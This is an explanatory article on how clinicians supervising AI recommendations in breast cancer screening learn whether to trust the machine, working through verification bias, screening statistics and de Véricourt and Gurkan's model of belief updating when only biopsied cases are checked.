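# Human oversight of machine recommendations in medical screening: continual and selective review

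## How screening decisions are made and whose results become known

Medical screening means examining people who have no symptoms, in the hope of finding a disease while it is still easy to treat. Breast cancer screening by mammography (an X-ray of the breast) is a large and unusually well documented example. In England, the health service screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000 women, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026).

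Machines now examine many screening images and give each one a risk score, an estimate of how likely the person is to have the disease. A clinician, here called the supervisor, sees the machine's recommendation and makes the final decision, such as whether to order a biopsy (removing a little tissue to examine in a laboratory).

The supervisor also has to decide how far to trust the machine. A biopsy shows fairly quickly whether a person has cancer, but if nobody orders one, a cancer may surface only years later, perhaps at another hospital. So clinicians judge the machine mostly on the cases in which somebody acted. The management scholars Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan argue that supervisors must learn from all of a machine's recommendations, including the ones that led to no action. Testing that argument requires first knowing who gets checked, how, and when.

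### From mammogram to biopsy

Women in England receive an invitation to breast screening every three years from the age of 50 until they turn 71. One or more trained readers examine each mammogram and decide whether anything on it is suspicious enough to recall the woman. Most women are not recalled, and a recall is far from a diagnosis. The next step is often more imaging, and a biopsy follows only if the new images still look suspicious.

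American radiologists record their judgement on a standard scale, BI-RADS. Winstead's *Some Women Avoid Breast Cancer Screening After False-Positive Mammogram Results* lists the scores that lead to further action. A 0 means the picture is unclear and the woman needs another mammogram within a few weeks. A 3 means the finding is "probably benign" and the mammogram should be repeated in six months. A 4 means a suspicious abnormality that may need a biopsy, and a 5 means cancer is highly likely and a biopsy should follow.

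Few screening examinations lead to a biopsy. *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee, 2023) analysed 458,175 American examinations by tomosynthesis, a newer, three-dimensional form of mammography. Radiologists recalled the woman after 38,203 of them (8.3%). Only 6,490 examinations, roughly one in seventy, led to a biopsy after a suspicious final assessment and so produced a tissue result. Of those biopsies, 2,303 found cancer.

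### One reader or two

*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that two readers, with a third to settle disagreements, are standard in Europe, while a single reader is the norm in the United States. In double reading, two trained people examine the same mammogram, generally independently. If both pass it, the woman gets the all-clear. If they disagree, either a third reader decides (arbitration) or the readers discuss it until they agree (consensus).

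*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,119,191 women through this process at 43 English centres. The first reader wanted to recall 5.3% of them. After the second reading and arbitration, 4.1% went back for tests, and 0.86% of all the women screened had cancer. About one recalled woman in five had cancer, compared with one in fourteen in the American figures. English readers recall a smaller share of women, and the women they screen have gone longer since their last mammogram.

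A second opinion is most useful when it is independent, but for two thirds of the women the second reader could see the first reader's decision. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screen, the second agreed 74.7% of the time when that decision was visible and 69.8% when it was hidden. When the first reader had passed the mammogram, the second recalled about 2.3% of women either way. Each centre largely followed its own practice on hiding decisions, so other differences between centres may explain part of the gap in agreement.

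The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) pooled three studies of film mammography and put sensitivity, the share of cancers found, at 83% with two readers and 75% with one. The second reader found about one extra cancer per 1,000 women. With two readers, there were 10 fewer false alarms per 1,000 women in one set of studies and 4 more in another. The July 2026 printing of the guidelines still suggests using two readers rather than one. It also suggests giving both readers support from artificial intelligence and not replacing the pair with one reader plus a machine, but rates the evidence for both of these suggestions about artificial intelligence as very low in certainty.

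Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, points out that this arrangement doubles the human labour in a job where the vast majority of examinations are negative. Several programmes have therefore tested letting a machine decide which mammograms a human needs to read.

### Ten thousand people and one machine

Suppose 10,000 people come for screening and 100 of them have cancer. The prevalence (the share of people screened who have the disease) is then 1%, close to the English figure. A machine scores every image and recommends either a biopsy or nothing. Its sensitivity (the share of diseased people it correctly flags) and specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly does not flag) are both 90%. The clinic biopsies everyone the machine flags and nobody else.

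| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and biopsied | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Not flagged, not biopsied | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The machine is right nine times out of ten, and it still raises eleven false alarms for every cancer it finds. There are simply so many more healthy people for it to be wrong about. The share of flagged people who really have the disease is the positive predictive value, and it follows from the other three quantities:

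positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Here the positive predictive value is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or 8.3%. In a group of 10,000 people with 10% prevalence, the same machine would flag 900 people with cancer and 900 without, for a positive predictive value of 50%. A supervisor who moves from a clinic for patients with symptoms to a screening programme could easily conclude that the software had got worse, even though it had not changed.

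The invented machine is about as accurate as real readers. The American radiologists whom Onega and colleagues studied had a sensitivity of 87.4%, a specificity of 92.2% and a positive predictive value of 6.9% among recalled women. The example is too generous in sending every flagged person to biopsy, since in practice further imaging clears most of them.

A verified case is one whose true disease status becomes known. In the example, the verified cases are the 1,080 in the top row of the table. Based on those cases alone, the machine's sensitivity would be 100%, because it flagged all 90 of the known cancers. Its specificity would be zero, because every healthy person in the row was a false alarm. The true figure is 90% for both. Statisticians call this distortion verification bias. It arises when people judge a test only on verified cases and those cases are not typical of the rest.

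Selective biopsy does not bias the positive predictive value, which depends only on the flagged people. A clinic that biopsies only those people can know exactly how often a flag is correct without knowing how many cancers it misses.

### Why nobody biopsies everyone

Biopsying the other 8,920 people as well would mean 892 biopsies for each missed cancer, nearly all of them on healthy people, and a needless biopsy does some harm. Needle biopsies are generally safe, but Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, report infections after 4–6% of open surgical biopsies and haematomas (pockets of clotted blood) after 2–10%. After ten years of yearly screening, 7–12% of women have had a biopsy that found no cancer.

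The fright of a false alarm may also keep women away from later screening. Winstead describes an analysis of 3.5 million American mammograms in which 77% of women came back for routine screening after a correct all-clear, but only 67% did after a false alarm that led to a biopsy. The rate was even lower, at 61%, among women told to return in six months for another look.

A missed cancer does more harm, because the tumour grows and the woman starts treatment later, with fewer options. In *Three layers and two revelations* (2026), a study of one hospital's screening records, cancers that came to light between screens were on average larger, of higher grade and more often invasive than those found at screening. This comparison somewhat overstates the harm of a miss, because some of the cancers found between screens were probably fast-growing ones that no reader could have seen at the earlier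 appointment.

The action threshold is the probability of disease above which a biopsy or other follow-up is judged worthwhile. It depends on how the harm of missing a cancer, *M*, compares with the harm of a needless biopsy, *B*. If *p* is the probability that the person has cancer, a biopsy is worth doing when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*, so the threshold is *B* / (*B* + *M*). On the BI-RADS scale, as Wang and colleagues describe it, findings with up to a 2% chance of cancer should be watched and those above 2% are candidates for biopsy. With a 2% threshold, the formula implies that one missed cancer is judged as bad as 49 needless biopsies.

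The clinic in the example is acting sensibly by that standard. A flagged person has an 8.3% chance of cancer, well above the threshold, while a person the machine passes has about a 0.1% chance, far below it. Not following up with the 8,920 people it passes is right for them as patients, but it also prevents the clinic from seeing the machine's misses.

Recall also has a threshold, and Dutch data show roughly where readers set it. In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues, 2026), 21 radiologists marked their degree of suspicion on a sliding scale during ordinary work, across 40,829 readings. They recommended recall in 2.26% of readings. Raising that rate by half a percentage point would find an estimated 0.14 more cancers per 1,000 examinations, and lowering it by the same amount would miss an estimated 0.27. The next five women per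 1,000 to be recalled would therefore each have about a 1 in 36 chance of cancer, compared with about 1 in 19 for the five who only just qualify now. The Dutch threshold seems to lie between a 3% and 5% chance of cancer. American readers recall more than three times as often, so they presumably act on weaker suspicions, and they find out whether cancer was present in more people as a result.

### Looking at a case and learning the truth about it

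People use the word "review" both for a human looking at a case and for someone finding out whether the patient had the disease.

If the supervisor in the example carefully reads all 10,000 images alongside the risk scores and agrees with the machine every time, a human has reviewed every case. But the clinic has still verified only 1,080 of them, and the supervisor has missed the same 10 cancers as the machine. If the supervisor instead overrides the machine (makes a final decision against its recommendation) and declines to biopsy 300 of the flagged people, the clinic verifies only 780 cases, and nobody finds out whether those 300 overrides were right. A supervisor can also order biopsies for people the machine passed. This adds some verified cases, but they are a poor guide to the others the machine passed, because the supervisor picked the ones that looked odd.

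In Norway's programme, for example, *Screening-detected breast cancers* counts 40,312 screens, out of 1,033,870, that readers discussed at consensus and then dismissed. These mammograms were among the most closely examined in the country, since at least one reader had found something suspicious in each. Doctors later diagnosed 117 of the women with interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. The consensus decision was an opinion about each woman, and the outcome for these 117 became known only through the later diagnosis.

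Selective reading means that humans look only at the cases the machine passes to them, or look at those cases more closely than the rest. Selective verification means learning whether the person had the disease only in cases where someone acted. A clinic can have either without the other. For example, it would have selective reading with nearly full verification if it let the machine clear the 8,920 unflagged people with no human reading, then matched all 10,000 names against a cancer registry a few years later.

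Continual review, which de Véricourt and Gurkan's argument calls for, means judging whether the machine was right on all its recommendations, or on a known random share of every group, including the cases in which nobody acted. This random share is called an audit sample, and its cases are checked whatever the machine recommended or the supervisor decided. In the example, an audit sample of 892 unflagged people would contain one missed cancer on average, and quite often none.

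Checking results against registries costs less, but it is slow and does not cleanly identify missed cancers. Onega and colleagues ended their data at 2018 because some American registries take up to three years to complete their records. Interval cancers are also not always cancers that screening missed. Of every 1,000 women screened in England, 8 are diagnosed at screening and 3 more have an interval cancer later, according to the *Interval cancers explained infographic*. When specialists review the earlier mammograms, they class about 20 of every 100 interval cancers as false negatives, meaning that screening failed to detect them. Of those 20, 13 had signs so subtle that most readers would have missed them, and 7 had signs that most readers would have caught.

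American law requires much less than continual review. The federal mammography rule in the eCFR (the online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations) requires each facility to collect outcome data on all its examinations, but to actively follow up only positive mammograms. A facility must review a cancer that appears after a negative mammogram only if the cancer happens to "become known to the facility". Each facility must calculate its positive predictive value, cancer detection rate and recall rate, and it can do so without learning what happened to people with negative results. The rule does not require facilities to calculate sensitivity. One large American database, the National Mammography Database, cannot calculate it because it has no link to cancer registries. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Performance Benchmarks for Screening Mammography* describes the federal requirement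 as "limited auditing" and adds that many facilities do more than it requires.

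## How a supervisor's trust changes when only biopsied cases are checked

A supervisor who learns the truth only about the people she sends for biopsy must still form an opinion of the machine. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) uses a mathematical model to work out what she would believe after a very long run of patients. The paper appeared online in *Management Science* in 2023 and in print in January 2026. Its results are proofs about an idealised supervisor, and the study involved no clinicians.

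When only biopsied cases are checked, a supervisor may never make up her mind about a machine that is better than she is, and may keep overriding it from time to time for as long as she works. If the machine is worse, she may become certain that it is better. Which of these errors can occur depends on the prevalence of the disease, and the first is the risk at the low prevalence found in cancer screening.

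Either failure can occur without prejudice against machines. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), a press release from the authors' business school, suggests that a supervisor's working conditions may prevent her from ever learning that the machine is good. People usually attribute overrides instead to algorithm aversion, which means rejecting machine advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

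### When she follows the machine

Each patient in the model either has the disease or does not. The supervisor and the machine each read the image and either flag it or pass it. The supervisor knows her own sensitivity and specificity. The machine is one of two types, one better than she is and one worse, and she does not know which. Her belief *b* is the probability she assigns to the machine being the better type. She orders a biopsy when the probability of disease, given both readings and her current belief, is at least the action threshold *r*.

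Suppose the supervisor has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%. The better machine, from the earlier table, has 90% for both, and the worse machine has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%. Prevalence is 1% and *r* is 1.5%.

If both readers flag the image, she orders a biopsy, and if both pass it, she does not. Her belief matters when they disagree. Say she passes an image that the machine flags. The odds that the woman has cancer are then

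odds = 1/99 × 0.20/0.85 × (0.9*b* + 0.7(1 − *b*)) / (0.1*b* + 0.2(1 − *b*))

The first factor is the odds of cancer before anyone reads the image. The second lowers those odds because the supervisor passed the image, and she passes 85% of healthy women but only 20% of those with cancer. The third raises them because the machine flagged the image, averaging over the two types of machine it could be. The flag counts for more when she trusts the machine more, and the probability of cancer reaches 1.5% when *b* is about 0.69. In the opposite disagreement, where she flags the image and the machine passes it, the probability is 1.5% when *b* is about 0.32.

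So she follows the machine when *b* is above 0.69 and follows herself when it is below 0.32. In between, she orders a biopsy only if both flag the image. If the machine really is the better type, her policy has these results among 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer:

| Her belief *b* | She orders a biopsy when | Cancers found | Needless biopsies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.69 | the machine flags | 90 | 990 |
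| 0.32 to 0.69 | both flag | 72 | 149 |
| Below 0.32 | she flags | 80 | 1,485 |

A threshold of 1.5% implies that one missed cancer is as bad as about 66 needless biopsies. By that measure, the supervisor's best policy is to follow the better machine, and her worst is to follow her own judgment. With other numbers, a flag from either reader can be enough in the middle zone, instead of both being required.

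### How a biopsy result changes her belief

After each biopsy she updates *b* by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. She multiplies her odds that the machine is the better type, *b*/(1 − *b*), by the probability of its call on this patient if it is the better type, divided by the probability of that call if it is the worse type. When she orders no biopsy, she leaves *b* unchanged.

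A false alarm halves the supervisor's odds that the machine is the better one, because the better machine flags 10% of healthy people and the worse one flags 20%. If she was 80% sure (odds of 4 to 1), one false alarm lowers her confidence to 67% (2 to 1), and she stops following the machine. A correctly flagged cancer would have raised her confidence only to 84%.

Adding is easier than multiplying, so de Véricourt and Gurkan track the logarithm of the odds. These log-odds are zero when *b* is one half, positive when she leans towards the better type and negative when she leans towards the worse. Each verified case then adds or subtracts a fixed amount:

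| What the biopsy shows | Chance of this call, better machine | Chance of this call, worse machine | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, machine flagged it | 0.90 | 0.70 | +0.25 |
| Cancer, machine passed it | 0.10 | 0.30 | −1.10 |
| Healthy, machine flagged her | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.69 |
| Healthy, machine passed her | 0.90 | 0.80 | +0.12 |

Her log-odds therefore follow a random walk, a sequence of random steps up and down. Nearly all of the paper's results depend on the sign of the average step. If it is positive, her log-odds eventually rise without limit and *b* approaches 1. If it is negative, they fall without limit and *b* approaches 0. If it is zero, they wander back and forth forever.

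### Always following herself, or always following the machine

De Véricourt and Gurkan begin with two simple benchmark policies. In one, the supervisor always follows her own reading and only observes the machine. She orders a biopsy for everyone she flags, so any of the four results in the table can occur. By Theorem 1, her belief always settles on the truth. In the example, the average step per patient is +0.006 if the machine is better and −0.008 if it is worse.

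This works because the machine has no influence on whom she biopsies. The model treats the two readers' mistakes as independent, so the machine is as likely to be right about the healthy women she flags as about any other healthy women, and the same holds for women with cancer. The biopsied cases therefore give her a fair sample of the machine's successes and failures within each group, though a smaller one than she would like.

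In the other benchmark she always follows the machine. She orders a biopsy for everyone it flags and for nobody else, so she sees only its correct flags (+0.25) and its false alarms (−0.69). If *p* is the prevalence, then

average step = *p* × sensitivity × 0.251 − (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity) × 0.693

where the sensitivity and specificity are those the machine really has. It takes 2.76 correct flags to make up for one false alarm. Her trust therefore grows only if more than 73% of the people the machine flags turn out to have the disease. The better machine reaches that mark at a prevalence of 23.5%, which de Véricourt and Gurkan write as p_B, and the worse machine reaches it at 44.1%, or p_W.

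Theorem 2 follows directly. Whichever type the machine is, the supervisor ends up certain that it is worse if prevalence is below p_B, and certain that it is better if prevalence is above p_W. She reliably learns the truth only if prevalence is between these two thresholds.

The supervisor is in effect comparing the machine's positive predictive value with a fixed pass mark, so prevalence determines the outcome. Mammography's predictive value is far below the 73% pass mark. Even in England, only about one in five recalled women has cancer.

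### When her belief decides which policy she uses

In the full model she moves between these policies as her belief changes. At 1% prevalence the average step per patient is:

| Her belief *b* | Better machine | Worse machine |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.69 (follows the machine) | −0.066 | −0.135 |
| 0.32 to 0.69 (both must flag) | −0.008 | −0.019 |
| Below 0.32 (follows herself) | +0.006 | −0.008 |

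When the machine is better, the supervisor loses trust while she follows it, because false alarms lower her belief in it until she goes back to her own reading. She then observes the machine fairly and slowly regains trust, until she starts giving its opinion some weight and false alarms lower her belief again. By Theorem 3, this cycle continues forever whenever the machine is better and prevalence is at or below p_B. Above p_B, the average step in her belief is positive in both outer zones, and she settles on the truth. The middle zone does not affect the outcome in either case, because chance eventually moves her out of it.

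The supervisor loses trust in the machine about ten times as fast as she regains it, so she ignores it most of the time, even though it is better than she is. Her trust keeps returning to the same range, so its rises and falls must cancel out in the long run. Given the averages in the table, this is possible only if she follows her own judgment for at least 57% of patients and the machine's for at most 9%.

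This is because she sees the machine's false alarms but not its correct all-clears. Among 1,000 women, with the supervisor following the better machine, the 9 cancers it flags add 2.3 to her log-odds and its 99 false alarms subtract 68.6. If she could also count the women it passed, the one missed cancer would subtract another 1.1, but the 891 correct all-clears would add 104.9. Her log-odds would then rise by 37.5 overall instead of falling by 66.3.

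An attentive supervisor might still tell the two machines apart without a single biopsy, because the better one flags about 11% of all women and the worse one would flag about 20%. De Véricourt and Gurkan show in their appendix that a supervisor who used Bayes' rule on everything she could observe, including the unverified cases, would learn the truth. Missing outcomes therefore cause the failure only if she also treats cases without a biopsy as uninformative.

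### Trusting a worse machine

With the worse machine at 1% prevalence, all three average steps are negative, so the supervisor correctly becomes certain that the machine is worse. By Theorem 4, this happens at any prevalence up to p_W. Above p_W she still becomes certain of an answer, but it may be wrong.

Suppose half of all patients have the disease and the action threshold is also 50%. In 100 patients, the worse machine correctly flags 35 people and raises 10 false alarms, so 78% of its flags are right, above the pass mark. It also misses 15 people with the disease, but nobody checks them while the supervisor is following the machine, and her log-odds rise by an average of 0.019 per patient. When she follows herself instead, she sees many of the machine's misses, and her log-odds fall by an average of 0.065. Her belief therefore moves away from the middle in both directions, and which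 end it reaches depends on luck. If she trusts the machine for long enough, she can go on trusting it permanently.

Cancer is prevalent enough in some groups of patients for this to happen. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that, among German women whose radiologists had help from AI, screening found cancer in 0.67% of all the women, 17.9% of those recalled and 64.5% of those who had a biopsy. Prevalence would be below the example's p_B for a machine that advised on every screened woman, or only on recalled women, and above p_W for one that advised on women already due for a biopsy.

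But the theorems also require that the right decision depends on which reader she believes. In the example, the odds at the threshold must therefore be between 0.82 and 2 times the odds of having the disease. At a prevalence of 64.5%, the threshold *r* would have to be between 60% and 78%. Doctors biopsy at far lower probabilities. With a threshold of 2%, the supervisor would biopsy all of these women even if both readers had passed the image, since the chance of cancer would still be at least 4.5%. She would then learn which of them had cancer, and false trust could not take hold. The danger in Theorem 4 is more relevant to decisions where acting needlessly is about as harmful as failing to act, such as whether to perform a risky operation.

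### How well the assumptions hold

Researchers have hardly tested any of this on people. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) surveyed 124 studies of people making decisions with AI help and found only 6 that told participants how their cases had turned out. For now, the main way to judge the model is to check what goes into it.

The action threshold *r* also matters in low-prevalence screening. At 1% prevalence, the example works only if *r* is between about 0.83% and 1.98%. The usual threshold of 2%, which varies between doctors according to Ross Shachter of Stanford Engineering, is just outside that range. At 2%, a supervisor who was certain the machine was the worse type would still not order a biopsy on her own flag if the machine had passed the image, because the chance of cancer would be only 1.98%. This removes the zone in which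 she follows her own judgment, where a better machine could have won back her trust, so her belief sinks to zero and stays there. At a threshold of 0.8% her belief also sinks to zero, because she biopsies too many of the machine's false alarms. Small changes to the example can therefore turn the endless wavering of Theorem 3 into a worse outcome, the permanent rejection of a better machine.

Real mistrust can also make things worse. De Véricourt and Gurkan first consider a supervisor who favours her own judgement when she decides but updates her belief correctly. Within limits, this moves the boundaries between the zones without changing where her belief ends up. They then consider a supervisor who gives the machine's mistakes too much weight when she updates. In the example, if she counts each mistake more than about 1.6 times as heavily as she should, she ends up certain that the machine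 is worse than she is, even though it is better.

#### Two types of machine

A real machine could have any combination of sensitivity and specificity, and it might be better than the supervisor at finding cancers but worse at recognizing healthy people. De Véricourt and Gurkan partly address this in another version of the model, where neither type of machine is simply better. One type flags too readily, so the supervisor should act only when both readers flag the image. The other is more cautious, so the supervisor should act when either reader flags it.

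If the machine is cautious and prevalence is low enough, the supervisor always ends up wrongly certain that it is the type that flags too readily. Once she requires two flags, she checks only cases that the machine has flagged, and any flag, right or wrong, is more typical of that type. She therefore keeps requiring two flags when one should be enough, and misses cancers as a result.

#### A machine whose accuracy never changes

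Commercial mammography software gets regular updates, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* notes. Its accuracy can depend on the equipment, as the title of *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* states. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's system at 12 British sites, the images differed enough from the earlier ones that the score at which the system flags a mammogram had to change.

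The model's supervisor would cope badly with a change of machine, because she never forgets earlier cases. Suppose she works with the worse machine for 5,000 patients while following her own reading, and the manufacturer then replaces it with the better one. By then her log-odds have fallen by about 39. They rise by only 0.006 per patient, so they take more than 6,000 further patients to recover. A real supervisor who heard about the upgrade would presumably start afresh, which the model does not allow.

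#### A supervisor who knows her own accuracy

Radiologists vary widely in accuracy, so we can't assume that the supervisor is average. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. Their sensitivity ranged from 63% to 97% and their specificity from 34% to 85%.

British readers can at least estimate their own accuracy through the PERFORMS self-assessment scheme. Chen, Dong and Gale (2014), in *Are abnormalities missed in the PERFORMS self-assessment scheme*, studied three rounds, each with 120 difficult cases and around 700 readers, who on average detected 82%, 86% and 93% of the cancers. But hard test cases are only a rough guide to accuracy in daily work.

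A small error in a supervisor's estimate of her own accuracy can greatly change when she follows the machine. If the supervisor in the example believes that she finds 85% of cancers when she really finds 80%, she follows the machine only when *b* is above 0.96, up from 0.69. She doesn't use her estimate of her own accuracy to update *b*, so the error affects how often she overrides the machine more than what she learns from each biopsy. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a consistent result from outside medicine, an experiment by Dargnies and colleagues in which managers had to choose between hiring people themselves and leaving it to an algorithm. When the managers received feedback on their own past hiring, the share who chose the algorithm rose from 34% to 50%.

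#### Independent mistakes

The model also assumes that the supervisor's errors are independent of the machine's, which seems to be wrong for mammography. In the British study, Google's system flagged 54.1% of all cancers but only 25.0% of the interval cancers, which the human readers had passed. If the errors were independent, the two figures should be about the same, so cancers that are hard for people to see appear to be hard for the machine too.

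This weakens even the reassuring Theorem 1. A supervisor who biopsies only the women she flags will tend to check the machine on the more visible cancers, so she will overestimate its sensitivity. The independence assumption is wrong, but it may still describe fairly well how doctors think. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which radiologists treated the machine's prediction and their own information as independent. They also gave the machine's predictions too little weight, so they did not follow Bayes' rule as the supervisor in the model does.

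#### A supervisor who thinks only of the current patient

The supervisor in the model never orders a biopsy just to find out whether the machine was right. That is reasonable for a doctor, and related theory suggests that she could keep a wrong belief even if she planned ahead. In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) study decision makers, such as a seller setting prices, who value what each choice will teach them. They prove that people who care even slightly less about the future than about the present can remain stuck near a wrong belief, even if they experiment optimally.

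*Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) reaches a similar result for people deciding how long to keep trying something risky. Those who follow an optimal rule either experiment forever or stop with too high an estimate of a rare bad outcome. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) proves that the bias also appears in much simpler learners: people who collect less evidence after poor results will, on average, underrate what they are judging. The supervisor's trust recovers because her position is a little different, in that she gets evidence about the machine even while she ignores its advice.

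#### No late news of missed cancers

The model leaves out information from interval cancers, the cancers that appear after screening. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* followed 99,013 screened women for two years. Screening found 704 cancers, and the researchers traced another 162 interval cancers.

News of cancers diagnosed later can make the supervisor's belief less accurate. Each cancer that the machine missed lowers her log-odds by 1.1, so if she has been following the better machine and later hears about its misses, she loses trust slightly faster than before. Late news raises her trust in the machine if she has been following her own judgment, because the machine will have flagged some of the cancers she passed, as Google's system did with a quarter of interval cancers. But she has to look up what the machine recommended at the time. She still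 hears nothing about the healthy women. In the two-year study, readers correctly passed more than 95,000 women, and no later diagnosis drew attention to them.

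## How much attention to unbiopsied cases restores learning

Women whom screening correctly clears make up most of a machine's cases, but the supervisor in the model ignores them. In an appendix to their paper, de Véricourt and Gurkan prove that she always reaches the right opinion of the machine if she learns the truth about every patient. They prove the same if she still learns the truth only from biopsies but also notes what the machine recommended for everyone else.

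The first result is unsurprising, because if she sees the truth in every case, her own decisions no longer affect what she learns. In the running example, her log-odds rise by 37.5 per 1,000 women with the better machine, as before, and fall by 45.5 with the worse one. But this requires finding out the truth about all 1,000 women, whereas the second result, Proposition 1, needs no extra biopsies.

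### Learning from cases nobody verified

When the supervisor and the machine both pass a woman, she has no biopsy, so the supervisor doesn't know whether they were right. But the supervisor can work out how often each type of machine would lead to this pair of readings. Both readers pass 75.8% of all women with the better machine, but only 67.4% with the worse one, because it raises more false alarms. This pair of readings is therefore 1.12 times as likely with the better machine, which adds 0.117 to the supervisor's log-odds that the machine is the better type.

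A biopsy showing that the woman was healthy would have added 0.118. The supervisor has learned almost as much without it, because nearly every woman whom both readers pass is healthy anyway. She can treat the other pairs of readings in the same way whenever she orders no biopsy:

| Her reading | Machine's reading | Share of women, better machine | Share of women, worse machine | Change in log-odds |
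|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 75.8% | 67.4% | +0.12 |
| Flag | Pass | 13.4% | 12.1% | +0.10 |
| Pass | Flag | 8.6% | 17.0% | −0.68 |

While she follows the better machine, the biopsies lower her log-odds by about 66 per 1,000 women, as before. The unverified cases now raise her log-odds by about 103. The net gain is 36.3, compared with 37.5 if she knew the truth about everyone. She would go from undecided to 95% sure after about 80 patients on average.

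*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* similarly shows that the bias it finds in simpler learners disappears, on average, for a learner who follows Bayes' rule.

### What she has to know already

Eighty patients is suspiciously few. The number is so low because the model assumes the supervisor already knows that the machine is one of exactly two types and how accurate each type is. Nearly everything she learns from the unverified cases comes from how often the machine flags a patient. Software that flagged women at random, at the better machine's rate of 10.8%, would look just as good by that measure. To detect it, she would have to compare its flags with her own, which requires knowing her own accuracy.

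Two readers can produce four pairs of readings. Since the four counts add up to the number of patients, they contain three independent pieces of information. There are five unknowns, though: the prevalence, and the sensitivity and specificity of each reader. *Integration of Distinct Analysis Strategies Improves Tissue-Trait Association Identification*, a genetics paper with the same statistical problem, gives this as the reason why comparing two methods usually takes a gold standard, a reference test that people treat as always right. If the supervisor knows her own sensitivity and specificity, only three unknowns remain, and she can solve for them. For the machine's sensitivity, the answer is

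machine's sensitivity = (*j* − (1 − her specificity) × *m*) / (prevalence × (her sensitivity + her specificity − 1))

where *m* is the share of women the machine flags and *j* is the share whom both readers flag. With the better machine, *m* is 10.8% and *j* is 2.205%, and the formula correctly gives 90%. With the random software, *j* would be only 1.69%, and the formula would give 10.8%.

A small error in her estimate of her own accuracy ruins the calculation. If she believed her specificity was 86% when it was 85%, the same counts would lead her to conclude that the prevalence was 2.5% and that the machine found only 42% of cancers. Because there are 99 healthy women for every woman with cancer, a slight error about the healthy women outweighs the evidence about the cancers. With an independent figure for the prevalence, she could at least tell that something was wrong.

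Radiologists' knowledge of their own performance is uneven. Cook and colleagues surveyed 174 radiologists by post in 2005 and 2006 and compared their estimates with their actual results. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Some radiologists overestimate mammography skills*, most estimated their cancer detection rate accurately, but as a group they seemed more confident in their skills than their performance warranted. Nearly all (96%) received audit reports. AuntMinnie's *Are rads overconfident in their mammography skills?* quotes the researchers as finding "minimal evidence" that these reports, clinical experience or fellowship training made the estimates more accurate. Even a correct detection rate would not be enough for the formula, because the rate leaves out the cancers the radiologist missed.

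The formula also assumes that the two readers make mistakes independently, which is doubtful. Under that assumption, she and the better machine in the example would flag the same 1.5% of healthy women by coincidence. If the overlap were actually 1.6%, perhaps because both misread the same harmless shadows, the formula would put the machine's sensitivity at an impossible 105%.

With a third reader, she would not need to know her own accuracy. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains that three tests with independent errors produce seven independent counts, as many as there are unknowns. European programmes with two human readers and a machine already have three sets of readings. But the readers would still share some mistakes, and estimating how far their errors overlap adds more unknowns.

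### When she pays only partial attention

A busy supervisor might notice the unverified cases without giving them their full due. Theorem 8 covers this possibility by giving them a weight *e* between 0 and 1. At 0 she ignores them, as in the basic model, and at 1 she counts them fully, as in Proposition 1. In between, each unverified case changes her log-odds by *e* times the full amount. While she follows the better machine, her average step per patient is then

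average step = −0.0664 + 0.1027 × *e*

This is zero when *e* is 0.65, the break-even weight that equation 83 of the appendix gives for the running example. The supervisor always ends up certain that the better machine is better if *e* is above 0.65, and otherwise she wavers forever. Giving unverified cases half the weight they deserve is therefore not enough.

However, she has made it much smaller. When she gives the unverified cases a weight of 0.5, she follows the better machine for 48% to 59% of patients in the long run, compared with at most 9% when she ignores those cases. With a weight of 0.1, the maximum rises only to 14%.

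Less attention is enough to prevent false trust in a worse machine. In the earlier example with a prevalence and an action threshold of 50%, the break-even weight is 0.26. (Equation 84, the formula for this case, has the better machine's probabilities in its denominator where the worse machine's belong. The figure here corrects that slip.)

Suppose a clinic audits a random tenth of the women the machine passes to find out their true condition, and the supervisor adds these cases to her usual biopsy results. If she counts each audited case once, her log-odds still fall by 56 per 1,000 women while she follows the better machine. With this counting, the clinic would have to audit 64% of the passed women to stop the fall. But if she counts each audited case ten times, because it represents ten women, her log-odds rise by 37.5 per 1,000 women on average. This is the same average rise as if she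 knew every woman's true condition, though with larger random swings. A small audit can therefore work if she knows what share of the passed women it covers and weights the cases accordingly.

### What distrust does

De Véricourt and Gurkan model a supervisor who favours her own judgement as taking a weighted average of two probabilities of disease, one based on her own reading and the other on the machine's. Under Theorem 5, the earlier results remain unchanged only if she still follows the machine when she is sure it is better and follows herself when she is sure it is worse.

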